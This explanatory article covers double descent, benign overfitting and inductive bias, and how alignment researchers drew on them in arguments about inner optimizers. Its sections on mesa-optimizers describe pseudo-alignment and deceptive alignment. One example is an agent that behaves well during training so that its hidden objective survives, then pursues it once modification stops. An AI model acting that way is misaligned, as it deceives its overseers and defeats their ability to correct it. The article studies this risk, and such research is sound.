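# Double descent and benign overfitting in AI alignment arguments

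## Background: large networks, inductive bias and the fear of inner optimizers

Double descent is a pattern in machine learning in which a model's error on new data can fall, rise and then fall again as the model grows past the size it needs to fit its training data exactly. Benign overfitting is the related finding that a model can fit its training data exactly, mistakes included, and still predict well. Both occur in large neural networks, among other methods, and both contradicted what most statistics textbooks taught. From December 2019 they also entered the literature on AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Some writers argued from double descent that large networks tend towards simple solutions, and that these might include systems with goals of their own. Others later cited the good predictions of large networks as a reason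 to think such systems are unlikely.

Both arguments start from the fact that several models can fit the same training data perfectly but behave differently on other inputs, and that training produces one of them.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) to sort strings of brackets into valid and invalid. Every valid string in the training data had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and nested them properly, while every invalid string did neither. A network could therefore score perfectly by counting or by checking the nesting. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. The researchers then tested them on strings such as ")(", which have equal counts but bad nesting. Some networks accepted these strings, some rejected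 them, and a small group went by the first bracket alone. One-layer networks never learned nesting. With two or three layers, the outcome depended on the training settings and on the random seed, which fixes a network's starting point and the order of its data.

The effect also appears outside toy examples. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained the language model BERT 100 separate times on one dataset to judge whether one sentence implies another. On test data similar to the training data, the 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs that swap subject and object ("the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor"), they scored between 0% and 66.2%. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports the same kind of divergence in medical imaging and in predicting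 clinical risk from health records.

### Parameters, training and the classical trade-off

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. A polynomial, y = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + …, is a convenient miniature, with the coefficients w as its parameters. Training begins from some setting of the parameters and computes a loss, a measure of how far the model's outputs lie from the right answers. Gradient descent works out in which direction the loss falls fastest and takes a small step that way:

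θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is all the parameters, ∇L is the slope of the loss, and η is the step size, or learning rate. The common version, stochastic gradient descent, estimates the slope from a small batch of examples at each step.

Training error is a model's average error on the examples it trained on, and test error is its average error on examples held back. Test error estimates the chance of a mistake only on new cases of the same sort. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) states the assumption that training cases and new cases are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. All the bracket networks generalized well by that standard, and they differed only on strings that the training distribution did not contain. Double descent and benign overfitting concern test error, while alignment writers mostly worry about what happens when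 the distribution changes.

Suppose the true relationship is y = x, and someone measures y at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 but records one value incorrectly, giving 0, 1, 3, 3, 4. The wrong value at x = 2 is label noise, a training example whose answer is incorrect, whether accidentally or deliberately. The best-fitting straight line is y = x + 0.2, which misses the truth by 0.2 everywhere. A fourth-degree polynomial has five coefficients, enough to pass through all five points with zero training error. But it overfits. Its average squared error against the truth between 0 and 4 is about 0.33, compared with 0.04 for the line, because the curve has to bend away from the truth on both sides of the bad point to hit it. A horizontal line would underfit because it is too rigid to follow the trend.

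The classical theory splits the expected squared error at a given x into three parts, as Lafon and Thomas (2021), in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*, set out:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise

If we repeated the measurements many times and fitted a new curve to each set, bias would be the gap between the truth and the average of those curves, and variance would be how much the curves scatter around that average. Noise is measurement error, which no model can remove. Small models tend to have high bias and low variance, and large models tend to have the reverse. Test error should therefore trace a U as parameters are added, with a "sweet spot" at the bottom. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) cites the standard textbook corollary that a model with zero training error has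 overfitted and will usually predict badly. Double descent is the observation that test error can fall again as more parameters are added.

The bias-variance decomposition doesn't require variance to rise when bias falls, so Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls the word "trade-off" a misnomer. A large model that leans towards simple fits can have both low bias and low variance.

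### Inductive bias

Give the polynomial a sixth coefficient. Infinitely many curves now pass through all five points, and they all have the form

q(x) + c · x(x−1)(x−2)(x−3)(x−4)

where q is the fourth-degree curve from before and c is any number at all. The added term vanishes at each measured point, so the training error is zero whatever c may be. At x = 5 it contributes 120c. With c = 0 the curve gives 15 there, and with c = −1/12 it gives 5, which is the truth. Training error cannot choose between them. Whatever does choose is the inductive bias: anything that makes a training process favour one model over another that fits the training data equally well.

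Gradient descent has an inductive bias even when nobody puts one in. For models that are linear in their parameters, as polynomials are, Lafon and Thomas prove that gradient descent starting from zero, with a small enough step, converges to the minimum-norm solution, which is the exact fit to the data with the smallest sum of squared parameters. In the example, this solution has c ≈ 0.08 and predicts about 25 at x = 5, which is worse than either curve above. So an inductive bias need not suit the problem, and it also depends on how the model is written down. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, build their polynomials from Legendre polynomials instead, and there the same minimum-norm rule favours low-degree curves and uses the high-degree pieces sparingly to fit the noise.

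Designers can also add a bias deliberately, which is called regularization. Ridge regression adds the sum of the squared parameters to the loss to penalize large parameters, and neural networks use a closely related method called weight decay. Wilson uses a penalty that grows with the power of x, adding γʲwⱼ² to the loss for the coefficient wⱼ of xʲ, with γ greater than 1. A fifteenth-degree polynomial with this penalty did as well as or better than both a plain quadratic and an unpenalized fifteenth-degree polynomial on all three of Wilson's test problems and at every amount of data. Early stopping, a cruder and very common method, halts gradient descent before the model has fitted every training point, usually when the error on held-back data stops improving.

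*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) describes an experiment in which the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, were replaced with random ones, leaving no pattern to learn. Ordinary networks still fitted the labels perfectly, with no change to the training settings. Sterkenburg and colleagues reason that networks restricted to simple functions would have shown high training error on the random labels. This makes it hard to believe that networks generalize simply because they cannot represent anything complicated. The same networks predict well when the labels are real, and they lose only a little accuracy with the usual regularizers switched off. Their inductive bias must therefore be largely a preference among functions they can reach, and much of it must come from the architecture, the training algorithm or both.

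Bayesian statistics can express such a preference as a prior, P(f), which is the probability of a function f before any data arrive. The likelihood, P(S|f), is the probability of seeing the training data S if f is the true function. The posterior, P(f|S), is proportional to the product of the two. For example, a function that takes three yes-or-no values and returns yes or no has eight possible inputs, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such functions. If a learner is trained on five of the inputs without label noise, eight functions fit the data. Each has likelihood 1, so their relative probabilities are the same as in the prior. On each unseen input, four of the eight return yes and four return no, so a flat prior makes both answers equally probable. The learner can therefore generalize in this setting only if its prior is not flat.

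Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this picture on networks learning functions of this yes-or-no type. The prior set by the architecture, combined with an approximate likelihood, accurately predicted which functions the networks reached under stochastic gradient descent. This prior favoured functions with short descriptions strongly enough to cancel out the exponentially greater number of complex functions. This is good evidence that these networks have some kind of simplicity prior, though functions of a few binary inputs are very different from language or planning.

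### Models with goals of their own

The alignment worry is that some of the models that fit the training data pursue the wrong goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the terms used to discuss this worry. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. The definition depends on this internal search rather than on behaviour, so a bottle cap is not an optimizer even though it reliably keeps water in a bottle.

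Gradient descent is an optimizer by this definition. The network it produces usually isn't one, but it could be. For example, a network trained on mazes might learn a procedure that compares routes and picks the one that scores best. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below"; a plainer term is inner optimizer. They compare this to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but produced human brains that search for ways to get food, company and comfort, and sometimes decide against having children. One reason they give for expecting inner optimizers is that a search procedure can be more compact than a long list of memorized responses.

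No one writes the inner optimizer's objective directly; training selects on outputs alone, so it can produce any objective that yields good outputs on the training data. Hubinger and colleagues call it pseudo-alignment when the inner objective agrees with the training objective on the training data but not in general. Their simplest example is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and these goals would lead to different behavior in a maze with blue doors. Often the wrong goal is a proxy, something that correlates with success in training. A cleaning robot whose objective is dust in its vacuum cleaner will clean floors well until it finds a potted plant and vacuums up the soil instead.

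Hubinger and colleagues expect pseudo-alignment to be common because many objectives agree with the intended one on the training data and few agree with it everywhere. This is a counting argument, an inference from "more possible models have this property" to "training will probably produce one". As with the eight surviving functions above, counting the candidates doesn't show which one training will favor. The count alone supports the conclusion only if the prior is roughly flat across the candidates, and a network with a flat prior would not generalize at all.

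Painting some of the training doors blue is an obvious remedy for pseudo-alignment of the red-door type, but it fails for deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because doing so serves a different goal that it holds. The 2019 paper illustrates this with an agent on a 3 × 3 grid. The designers want it to reach corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible over five rounds. Training can change the agent only after each of the first two rounds, and if it goes to B in either of them, training replaces its objective with A. The agent reaches B only once if it goes there in the first round, but three times if it goes to A in the first two rounds and B in the rest. An agent that knows these rules therefore achieves more of its own goal by behaving well in training.

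The example assumes three conditions that Hubinger and colleagues consider necessary. The model's objective must extend across changes to its parameters. The model must be able to represent that training is selecting it for some objective, and roughly what that objective is. It must also expect the threat of modification to end eventually. Hubinger and colleagues called their analysis speculative and wrote that the systems of 2019 did not contain dangerous inner optimizers.

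### From behaviour to inductive bias

Suppose that two models, one deceptive and one that shares the designers' goal, both fully satisfy the training objective at the end of training. They have the same loss on every training example. If that loss is zero, and the loss function is something like squared error, the gradient is also zero, so gradient descent changes neither model. Adding training examples does not separate them either, because a sufficiently capable deceptive model gives the right answer on those too. Evan Hubinger, the 2019 paper's first author, concluded in a later talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, that which model training produces therefore depends on inductive bias. In Bayesian terms, the two models have equal likelihood, so any difference in their posterior probability comes from the prior. Hubinger added that researchers do not understand these biases well.

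The conclusion covers only behaviour during training. Models that behave alike can differ visibly inside. Li and colleagues could usually predict which bracket rule a network would follow on new strings by looking at its attention patterns on familiar ones. These patterns show which symbols the network weighs most heavily. But those networks were tiny, the experimenters knew the candidate rules in advance, and nothing in the setup favoured concealment.

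How much we could learn from a general fact about inductive bias depends on how regular training is. In Hubinger's talk, low path dependence means that similar training runs all end at essentially the same simple solution, while high path dependence means that the result depends on which internal structures happen to form first. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence, citing earlier work by Mingard's group, but counted the scattered BERT scores as evidence for high path dependence. The bracket networks don't fit easily with any simple version of low path dependence. Weight decay is supposed to push networks towards simpler solutions, but it moved two-layer networks towards nesting and one- and three-layer networks towards counting, so the simplest rule for that task, if there is one, changes with the architecture.

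Double descent, an empirical regularity, seemed to fill this gap by showing which solutions large networks tend to learn when many solutions fit the data. Did the alignment writers who relied on double descent and benign overfitting interpret the learning results correctly? And did any conclusion about safety depend on those results?

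## Double descent: what was measured and when it appears

Belkin and colleagues named double descent, but other researchers had seen parts of the curve long before. Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, trace it in linear models to the late 1980s, and Wilson credits work that Manfred Opper published about three decades ago. Belkin's group made the wider claim that many kinds of model follow the same curve. Test error peaks at the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can only just fit all its training data. Beyond that size, models are overparameterized and test error falls again in a second descent, often to below the lowest point of the textbook U-shaped curve.

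### Random features, small networks and forests

The cleanest of the group's experiments used random Fourier features, a model of the form

h(x) = a₁φ(x; v₁) + a₂φ(x; v₂) + … + a_Nφ(x; v_N)

Here x is an image, and each φ is a wave that runs through the space of images in a direction v. The experimenters drew the directions at random and kept them fixed, so training set only the coefficients a. The model is therefore linear in its parameters, as polynomials are, and least squares can find its best fit exactly. The experimenters fitted it to 10,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits. When several settings of the coefficients fitted the data exactly, they took the minimum-norm solution.

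Test error peaked at N = 10,000, one feature per picture, where the model could not classify digits. With more features, the error fell below its lowest value before the peak, and the limiting model with infinitely many features did better than every finite one. The group found the same pattern with photographs, house numbers, recorded speech and newsgroup posts, and did not report adding label noise in any of these experiments.

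The small neural networks had one hidden layer and trained on 4,000 of the digits. Each had ten outputs, one per digit, so an exact fit should take about 4,000 × 10 = 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units, and the peak appeared at about that size. By the same count, a network for ImageNet, which has about a million photographs in a thousand categories, might need a billion parameters to reach the threshold, more than many ImageNet networks had at the time.

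However, the training procedure changed at the threshold. Below it, each network started from the trained weights of a smaller one, with random values for the added units, and its learning rate decreased during training. Above it, every network started from random weights and trained at a constant learning rate for 6,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Belkin and colleagues reused weights because small networks are sensitive to their starting point, and the resulting scatter can hide the curve. But changing the procedure where the curve turns could account for some of the peak. When they started all the networks from random weights, the results varied much more, though they could still make out two descents.

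Decision trees, which classify an input by a series of yes-or-no questions, are weaker evidence. The group increased the number of leaves on a single tree until it could fit the training data exactly, then added more trees and averaged their predictions, which makes a forest. The horizontal axis of their graph shows the number of leaves up to that threshold and the number of trees beyond it. Averaging several predictors usually lowers error anyway, so the forest result does not show that a single model keeps improving as it grows past the threshold.

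### Deep networks: size, training time and data

In December 2019 a group from Harvard and OpenAI looked for the same curve in modern deep networks. A parameter count could not locate the threshold for them, because whether a network fits its data also depends on how long it trains and how hard the labels are to learn. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, therefore defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure T:

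EMC(T) = the largest n for which the average training error of T on n examples is at most ε

T covers everything about the training, including the architecture, the optimizer and the number of steps. The group used ε = 0.1. They conjectured that when the effective model complexity is well below or well above the number of training examples, any change that increases the complexity will lower test error. When the two numbers are close, such a change may lower or raise test error. They called the hypothesis informal because they had no principled way to choose ε or to define "well below" and "well above".

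In their main experiment, they trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10. They varied the width of its layers up to the standard size and gave 15% of the training images a random wrong label, fixed throughout training. Each network trained for 4,000 epochs with Adam, a variant of stochastic gradient descent, at a learning rate of 0.0001. They randomly cropped and flipped the images, and used neither weight decay nor dropout (a regularizer that switches off random parts of the network during training). As width increased, test error peaked where training error first came close to zero, then fell.

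For the translation experiments, the group trained six-layer Transformers on 160,000 German–English sentence pairs, and on 200,000 English–French pairs sampled from a larger set. They added no label noise. They trained for 80,000 gradient steps without dropout but with label smoothing, a mild regularizer that moves 10% of the target probability from the correct word to the rest of the vocabulary. They varied model size by changing the embedding dimension, which is how many numbers represent each word. They measured test loss as perplexity per token, which is lower when the model gives the right next word a higher probability. This loss also peaked at an intermediate model size and then fell.

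Test error followed a similar curve as training time increased, a pattern now known as epoch-wise double descent. With 20% label noise on CIFAR-10, the test error of a large ResNet18 fell, rose until training error approached zero, and then fell again. The test error of a medium-sized network that could barely fit the data fell and then rose, so stopping early was best for it. The test error of a small network only fell.

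More training data could also make a model worse. Adding examples lowers the whole error curve but also moves the threshold towards larger models, because there is more to fit. For translation models of certain sizes, Nakkiran and colleagues measured a higher test loss with 18,000 training samples than with 4,000. These models were well past the threshold with the smaller dataset but close to it with the larger one.

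The results depended heavily on label noise:

| Data and network | Added label noise | Peak as size grows | Peak as training continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | none | no | no |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 10–20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-10, five-layer network trained with SGD | none | no | no |
| CIFAR-10, five-layer network trained with SGD | 10–20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | none | yes | no |
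| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 10–20% | yes | yes |
| Translation, Transformer | none | yes | no |

On CIFAR-10 without label noise, the ResNet18 curve had a plateau where the noisy runs had a peak. The five-layer network did have a peak on CIFAR-10 without label noise when the group trained it using Adam and no crops or flips. They found no second descent over training time in any setting without label noise.

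### A worked example with two weights

Linear regression with two weights is small enough to do by hand. Suppose that y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and that the true weights are (1, 1). Three observations arrive one after another:

- x = (−1, 3) with answer 3. The true answer is 2, so the label is 1 too high.
- x = (0, 1) with answer 0. The true answer is 1, so the label is 1 too low.
- x = (1, 0) with answer 1, which is correct.

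*More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) explains that gradient descent starting from zero finds the minimum-norm solution when there are no more data points than weights, and the ordinary least-squares fit when there are more. If new inputs vary equally in all directions, the expected test error is the squared distance between the fitted and true weights, plus noise that no model can predict, so we only need to track the squared distance.

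With no data the weights stay at (0, 0), and the squared error is 1² + 1² = 2.

The first point requires −w₁ + 3w₂ = 3. A line of weights satisfies this equation, and the shortest solution is a multiple of the input, (3/10) × (−1, 3) = (−0.3, 0.9). The squared error falls to 1.3² + 0.1² = 1.7.

The second point requires w₂ = 0, and the equation from the first point then gives w₁ = −3. The only exact fit is (−3, 0), whose squared error is 4² + 1² = 17.

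With the third point no exact fit exists, because (−3, 0) predicts −3 there and the label is 1. Least squares minimizes

(−w₁ + 3w₂ − 3)² + w₂² + (w₁ − 1)²

Setting both slopes to zero gives 2w₁ − 3w₂ = −2 and −3w₁ + 10w₂ = 9. The solution is (7/11, 12/11), or about (0.64, 1.09), and the squared error is (4/11)² + (1/11)² ≈ 0.14.

Why does the second point do so much damage? The weights (−3, 0) already fitted the first point exactly, but the minimum-norm rule passed over them for a shorter solution. After the second point they are the only exact fit, so the rule has nothing to choose between. They are also a bad fit, because the inputs (−1, 3) and (0, 1) point in nearly the same direction and reveal little about w₁ on its own. If the labels are off by e₁ and e₂, the exact fit is

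w₂ = 1 + e₂ and w₁ = 1 + 3e₂ − e₁

With e₁ = 1 and e₂ = −1, two label errors of size 1 produce an error of 4 in w₁. Fitting the same two points with correct labels would have recovered (1, 1) exactly.

The spike does not depend on an unlucky pair of signs. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each of the two errors is +1 or −1. The last two columns below split the average squared error over the possible outcomes into squared bias and variance:

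| Points | Fitted weights in the example | Squared error in the example | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | (−0.3, 0.9) | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| 2 | (−3, 0) | 17 | 0 | 11 |
| 3 | (0.64, 1.09) | 0.14 | 0 | 0.19 |

Nakkiran's formula for d weights and n random points gives the same picture at realistic sizes. Below the threshold number of points, the expected squared error is approximately

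(1 − n/d)‖β‖² + σ² n/(d − n)

where ‖β‖ is the length of the true weight vector and σ² is the variance of the label noise. The left-hand term shrinks as data arrive, while the right-hand term grows without limit as n approaches d. With 1,000 weights, ‖β‖ = 1 and σ = 0.1, the error is about 0.19 at 900 points and 1.0 at 990. Past the threshold the error is approximately σ²d/(n − d), which is 0.01 at 2,000 points. A little noise is therefore enough for a large peak when there are many weights, but with no noise at all this formula has no peak.

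*Double Descent Demystified* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) identified three conditions that the spike in linear regression requires together. The training inputs must vary only slightly in some direction. The labels must contain something along that direction that even the best linear model cannot capture, either noise or a pattern too complicated for it. The test inputs must vary a lot in that direction. The smallest nonzero singular value of the training inputs measures how much they vary in their weakest direction, and the fit divides label errors by this value. In the worked example, this value is 3.16 with one point, 0.30 with two and 1.0 with three. Spikes appeared in real data on life expectancy, Californian housing and diabetes, and removing any one of the conditions removed them.

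### Why the error comes down again

The minimum-norm explanation also applies to the usual double descent graph, where the data are fixed and the model grows, rather than the reverse as in the example. At the threshold, there is effectively one exact fit, and every error in the labels distorts it. Each added parameter allows more exact fits, some with smaller norms. Belkin and colleagues saw this in their random-feature models, where the norm of the coefficients peaked together with the test error and then fell. In a small illustration, they fitted ten points with random features that produce a jagged line. The scaled norm of the coefficients was about 695 with 40 features and about 159 with 4,000, where the line looked smoother.

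They also proved that, for data without noise, the largest error of any exact fit has an upper bound proportional to the norm of the fit plus the norm of the true function, so the minimum-norm fit has the smallest bound. The theorem applies to a particular space of smooth functions and a norm suited to it. For ordinary neural networks, they conjectured, with some support, that gradient descent similarly tends to find solutions with small norms.

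A second descent requires an inductive bias that suits the problem, as well as a large model. In a blog post about their paper, Nakkiran and colleagues used gradient descent to fit a polynomial of degree 1,000 to a few points, and the curve stayed close to the true function. Schaeffer and colleagues got a similar result with up to 200 Legendre polynomials. But a minimum-norm fit in plain powers of x can be poor, as the earlier example of the line y = x showed.

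Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, offered an explanation based on variance. To measure variance they needed networks trained on separate data, so they split the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 in half and trained a 34-layer ResNet on each half. They did this for three random splits, at widths from one-eighth to four times the standard size. As the networks widened, bias fell steadily, while variance rose, peaked and then fell instead of continuing to rise as in the textbook account.

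Test error is the sum of the bias and variance curves, so its shape depends on which is larger. As models grow, error falls steadily if bias dominates throughout, and rises then falls if variance does. Double descent appears when bias dominates in small models and the variance peak is high enough to show in medium-sized ones. In most of the group's experiments, error only fell. Adding label noise raised the variance and made double descent appear, which explains why Nakkiran's group saw the peak most clearly in noisy data.

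In linear regression the two explanations describe the same process, because the minimum-norm rule keeps the variance low by limiting how far the weights can move in response to noise. In the table above, the variance is 0.1 with one point, where many sets of weights fit and the rule picks among them, and 11 with two points, where only one set fits. For deep networks, Yang and colleagues measured the fall in variance but called its cause the main unexplained mystery, and they conjectured that regularization was responsible. They measured this fall as networks got wider. Deeper networks had lower bias but higher variance, so making a model bigger does not always lower its variance.

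### The second descent during training

Neither explanation applies easily to epoch-wise double descent. The number of parameters is fixed during a training run, so the set of exact fits stays the same. If the late improvement came from a better choice among exact fits, the network would first have to memorize the wrong labels in a way that raises test error, then move to a better fit. Whatever inductive bias favors the better fit was also present from the start of the run. In linear regression, gradient descent from zero first learns the directions in which the inputs vary most, then those in which they vary less. When noise affects all directions equally, as most analyses assume, this produces no second descent over time.

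Stephenson and Lee produced epoch-wise double descent in a linear model by adding noise only to the directions the model learns quickly. Test error falls as the model learns these directions, rises as it fits their noise, and falls again as it learns the slower but informative ones. They concluded that epoch-wise double descent needs a minimum amount of noise, and tested this with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, using up to 10% random labels and ten random seeds for each setting. In the wider networks, the second descent appeared above about 2.5% noise. With much more noise, test error still fell a second time but never below its first minimum, so early stopping gave the better model.

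They also changed the training dynamics so that the second descent disappeared, and the resulting networks predicted as well as or better than networks trained the standard way. This conflicts with the effective model complexity hypothesis, under which the peak should appear whenever longer training takes a network across the threshold.

Recent work mostly supports the idea that networks learn different things at different speeds. *Forget Me Not* (2025) reports that most of the examples a network learns late in training on noisy data have correct labels, and that the test examples it gets right in the second descent are often different from the ones it forgot during overfitting. In *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), removing the label noise removed the second descent. But deliberately wrong labels may not be the only cause. In *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data*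 (2025), classifiers of simulated particle collisions showed epoch-wise double descent when some classes were much rarer than others, but not when the classes were balanced. The unbalanced dataset was also almost nine times as large, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of balance.

If this account is right, the late fall in test error comes from learning more of the true pattern. This fall does not require the network to replace a complicated solution with a simple one, so it is weak evidence that longer training makes networks simpler.

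### When the peak disappears

Nakkiran's group argued that label noise stands in for any mismatch between the data and what the model can easily represent, and is not itself fundamental to double descent. Suppose a fixed rule, too complicated for the network to learn, determined which labels to change. A perfect predictor could undo the changes, but they would be effectively random to the network, and its test error would show the same peak. This fits the peaks that appeared without added noise on CIFAR-100 and in translation, which are both hard tasks. However, those peaks were smaller than the ones with added noise, and on CIFAR-10 they were mostly absent.

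Regularization can remove the peak even when the labels are noisy. In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) studied linear regression with a ridge penalty of strength λ. They proved that expected test error never rises with more data if λ is optimal and the inputs vary equally in all directions. The optimal λ is then dσ²/‖β‖², where d is the input dimension, σ² is the variance of the label noise and β is the vector of true coefficients. They proved the same for increasing model size in a related setting, where the model is fitted to a random projection of the input.

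For the worked example, this formula gives λ = 2 × 1/2 = 1. Without regularization, the squared errors with zero, one, two and three points, averaged over the same coin tosses, were 2, 1.7, 11 and 0.19. With λ = 1 they were 2, 1.69, 1.46 and 0.50. The penalty keeps the weights from growing large to fit the noise, but it makes the error somewhat higher once there is enough data. The regularized model also no longer fits its training data exactly.

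The group also tested five-layer image networks on CIFAR-100, chosen because they show a peak in test error without added noise. With the best weight decay for each size, test error fell almost steadily as the networks grew. The best value varied with size, so a designer who uses one value for all sizes may still see the peak. In theory, tuning does not always work. The group constructed a dataset with very uneven noise for which the best-tuned ridge regression did slightly worse with two examples than with one.

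Early stopping often has the same effect, since the network never reaches zero training error. Nakkiran's group found one exception in 2019, when ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 without label noise still showed a peak over model size even with the best stopping time. OpenAI's *deep double descent*, a short summary of the 2019 results, describes double descent as occurring "when not using early stopping or regularization".

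Test error can also descend more than twice. *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data* (2026) cites earlier analyses in which another peak appears far beyond the interpolation threshold, when the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of training examples. Enlarging a model that is already past the threshold can therefore still make it worse.

Researchers continue to find double descent in new settings, including diffusion models, which many image generators use (*Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, 2026). However, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, count it among the "edge cases" of deep learning, surprising effects that rarely appear in practice. They point out that ordinary training includes regularization, both deliberate and incidental, and that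 the curve is generally absent from studies of how language models improve with size. They add that a raw parameter count may be a poor measure of a neural network's complexity, which is why some researchers prefer an effective number of parameters.

Jeffares and van der Schaar's criticism applies to the peak, and they do not dispute that networks far past the threshold can predict well. They also credit double descent with making researchers reconsider memorization, benign overfitting and the bias-variance trade-off. They recommend using it to test general theories of deep learning and see little value in explaining the curve for its own sake.

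## The 2019 argument from double descent to inner optimizers

Double descent reached alignment writing within a day of the deep-network results, which Nakkiran's group announced on 5 December 2019. Evan Hubinger summarized them in *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”* (2019) on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers discuss their work. Most of the post explains the experiments, but a few sentences connect them to inner optimizers. Soon afterwards, at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked Hubinger why double descent mattered so much. Hubinger answered on 18 December with a follow-up post, *Inductive biases stick around* (2019). Even before the first post, Hubinger had included double descent in talks about inner optimizers, starting after reading Belkin and colleagues.

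### Why the second descent seemed relevant to safety

Hubinger explained the curve much as Belkin's group had. At the interpolation threshold, very few models fit the training data exactly, while past it many do, and the inductive bias determines which one training produces. Hubinger called the fall in test error past the threshold strong evidence that modern machine learning depends on two implicit biases, a simplicity prior and a speed prior, the second of which favours models that need little computation to produce an answer.

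Such biases could also be dangerous. An inner optimizer is a compact way to produce good behaviour, so a preference for compact models should favour it. The same preference should favour proxy goals that are simpler or quicker to evaluate than the goal the designers intended. For deceptive alignment, Hubinger only pointed to two older arguments in alignment theory, one about the universal prior, which gives each computer program a probability that halves with every added bit of length, and one about the smallest circuits that can perform a given task. In both cases, alignment researchers had argued that selecting hard enough for simplicity or speed might produce a program with goals of its own.

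Hubinger did not claim to know what the bias was, and called this the most important open question. Keskar and colleagues had proposed that stochastic gradient descent jumps out of narrow dips in the loss and settles in broad ones, where solutions tend to generalize better. Another possibility was Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network probably contains, by chance, a small subnetwork whose starting values are already close to a good solution. Hubinger guessed that a network far past the threshold can rely on such subnetworks, while a network at the threshold needs its full capacity to fit the data and so generalizes worse.

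Hubinger also described double descent as "highly universal" in deep learning and wrote that label noise exaggerates the peak. That overstates the evidence, because ResNet18 showed no peak on CIFAR-10 until the experimenters added label noise. In their announcement, Nakkiran and colleagues concluded more narrowly that neither the old rule (overly large models do worse) nor the newer one (bigger is always better) holds everywhere. They explained that the effect of size depends on which descent a model is on.

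### The belief that priors wash out

Hubinger wrote the follow-up to oppose the belief that simplicity stops mattering as machine learning becomes more powerful. The belief has a basis in Bayesian statistics. The posterior odds between two hypotheses equal the prior odds times the ratio of their likelihoods:

P(A|S) / P(B|S) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(S|A) / P(S|B)]

Suppose the prior favours hypothesis A over hypothesis B by 1,000 to 1, and each new example is twice as probable under B. After 10 examples the odds are about even, and after 20 they favour B by more than 1,000 to 1. With enough data the prior hardly matters, provided it gave B some probability. Hubinger had heard people conclude from this that inductive biases will become negligible as datasets and models grow.

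But if A and B both fit every training example exactly, as two overparameterized networks can, the odds are still 1,000 to 1 after a million examples. Hubinger argued that all the improvement past the interpolation threshold must come from the prior, because training error is already zero there. Double descent occurs without explicit regularization, so Hubinger attributed the prior to the architecture and stochastic gradient descent.

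Shah replied that inductive bias matters less when the data grows and the model stays fixed, but more when the model grows and the data stays fixed. Double descent is consistent with both claims, so it does not show whether inductive bias matters more or less when data and models grow together.

### Likelihood descent and prior descent

Hubinger suspected that even a purely Bayesian learner could show double descent if its set of available hypotheses grew during training and it selected the one with the highest posterior probability at each step. On noisy data, it would first find hypotheses with increasing likelihood, which Hubinger called the "likelihood descent". Near the threshold, it would start to fit the noise, and test error would rise. Once it fit the data exactly, likelihood could not improve further, so a new hypothesis could replace the current one only by having a higher prior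 probability. Hubinger called this stage the "prior descent".

An invented example, with probabilities measured in bits, shows how this could work. A probability of 2⁻ᵇ corresponds to b bits, so the hypothesis whose prior and likelihood add up to the fewest bits has the highest posterior.

| Newly available hypothesis | Likelihood cost | Prior cost | Total cost | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
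| Crude rule | 60 | 10 | 70 | 30% |
| Better rule | 40 | 15 | 55 | 20% |
| Contorted exact fit | 0 | 50 | 50 | 35% |
| Simpler exact fit | 0 | 30 | 30 | 15% |

The learner switches to each hypothesis as it arrives, because each has a lower total penalty than the one before. Test error falls, rises and falls again, and the last switch lowers only the prior's part of the penalty. The test errors are assumptions, though. In a real problem, the simpler fit predicts better only if the prior suits the data.

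Shah pointed out that a Bayesian learner weighs the prior from the start, so both quantities drive the initial descent. Such a learner might also never memorize noise. If the contorted fit took 60 bits to encode under the prior, its total would exceed the better rule's 55, so the learner would not select it and test error would never rise. Hubinger granted the point about the initial descent for Bayesian learners but thought that real training may give the prior too little weight. In the example, halving the prior's weight does give the contorted fit the lower total, at 30 bits against 47.5 for the better rule. Neither offered evidence about how much weight real training gives its implicit prior.

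### The argument in numbered premises

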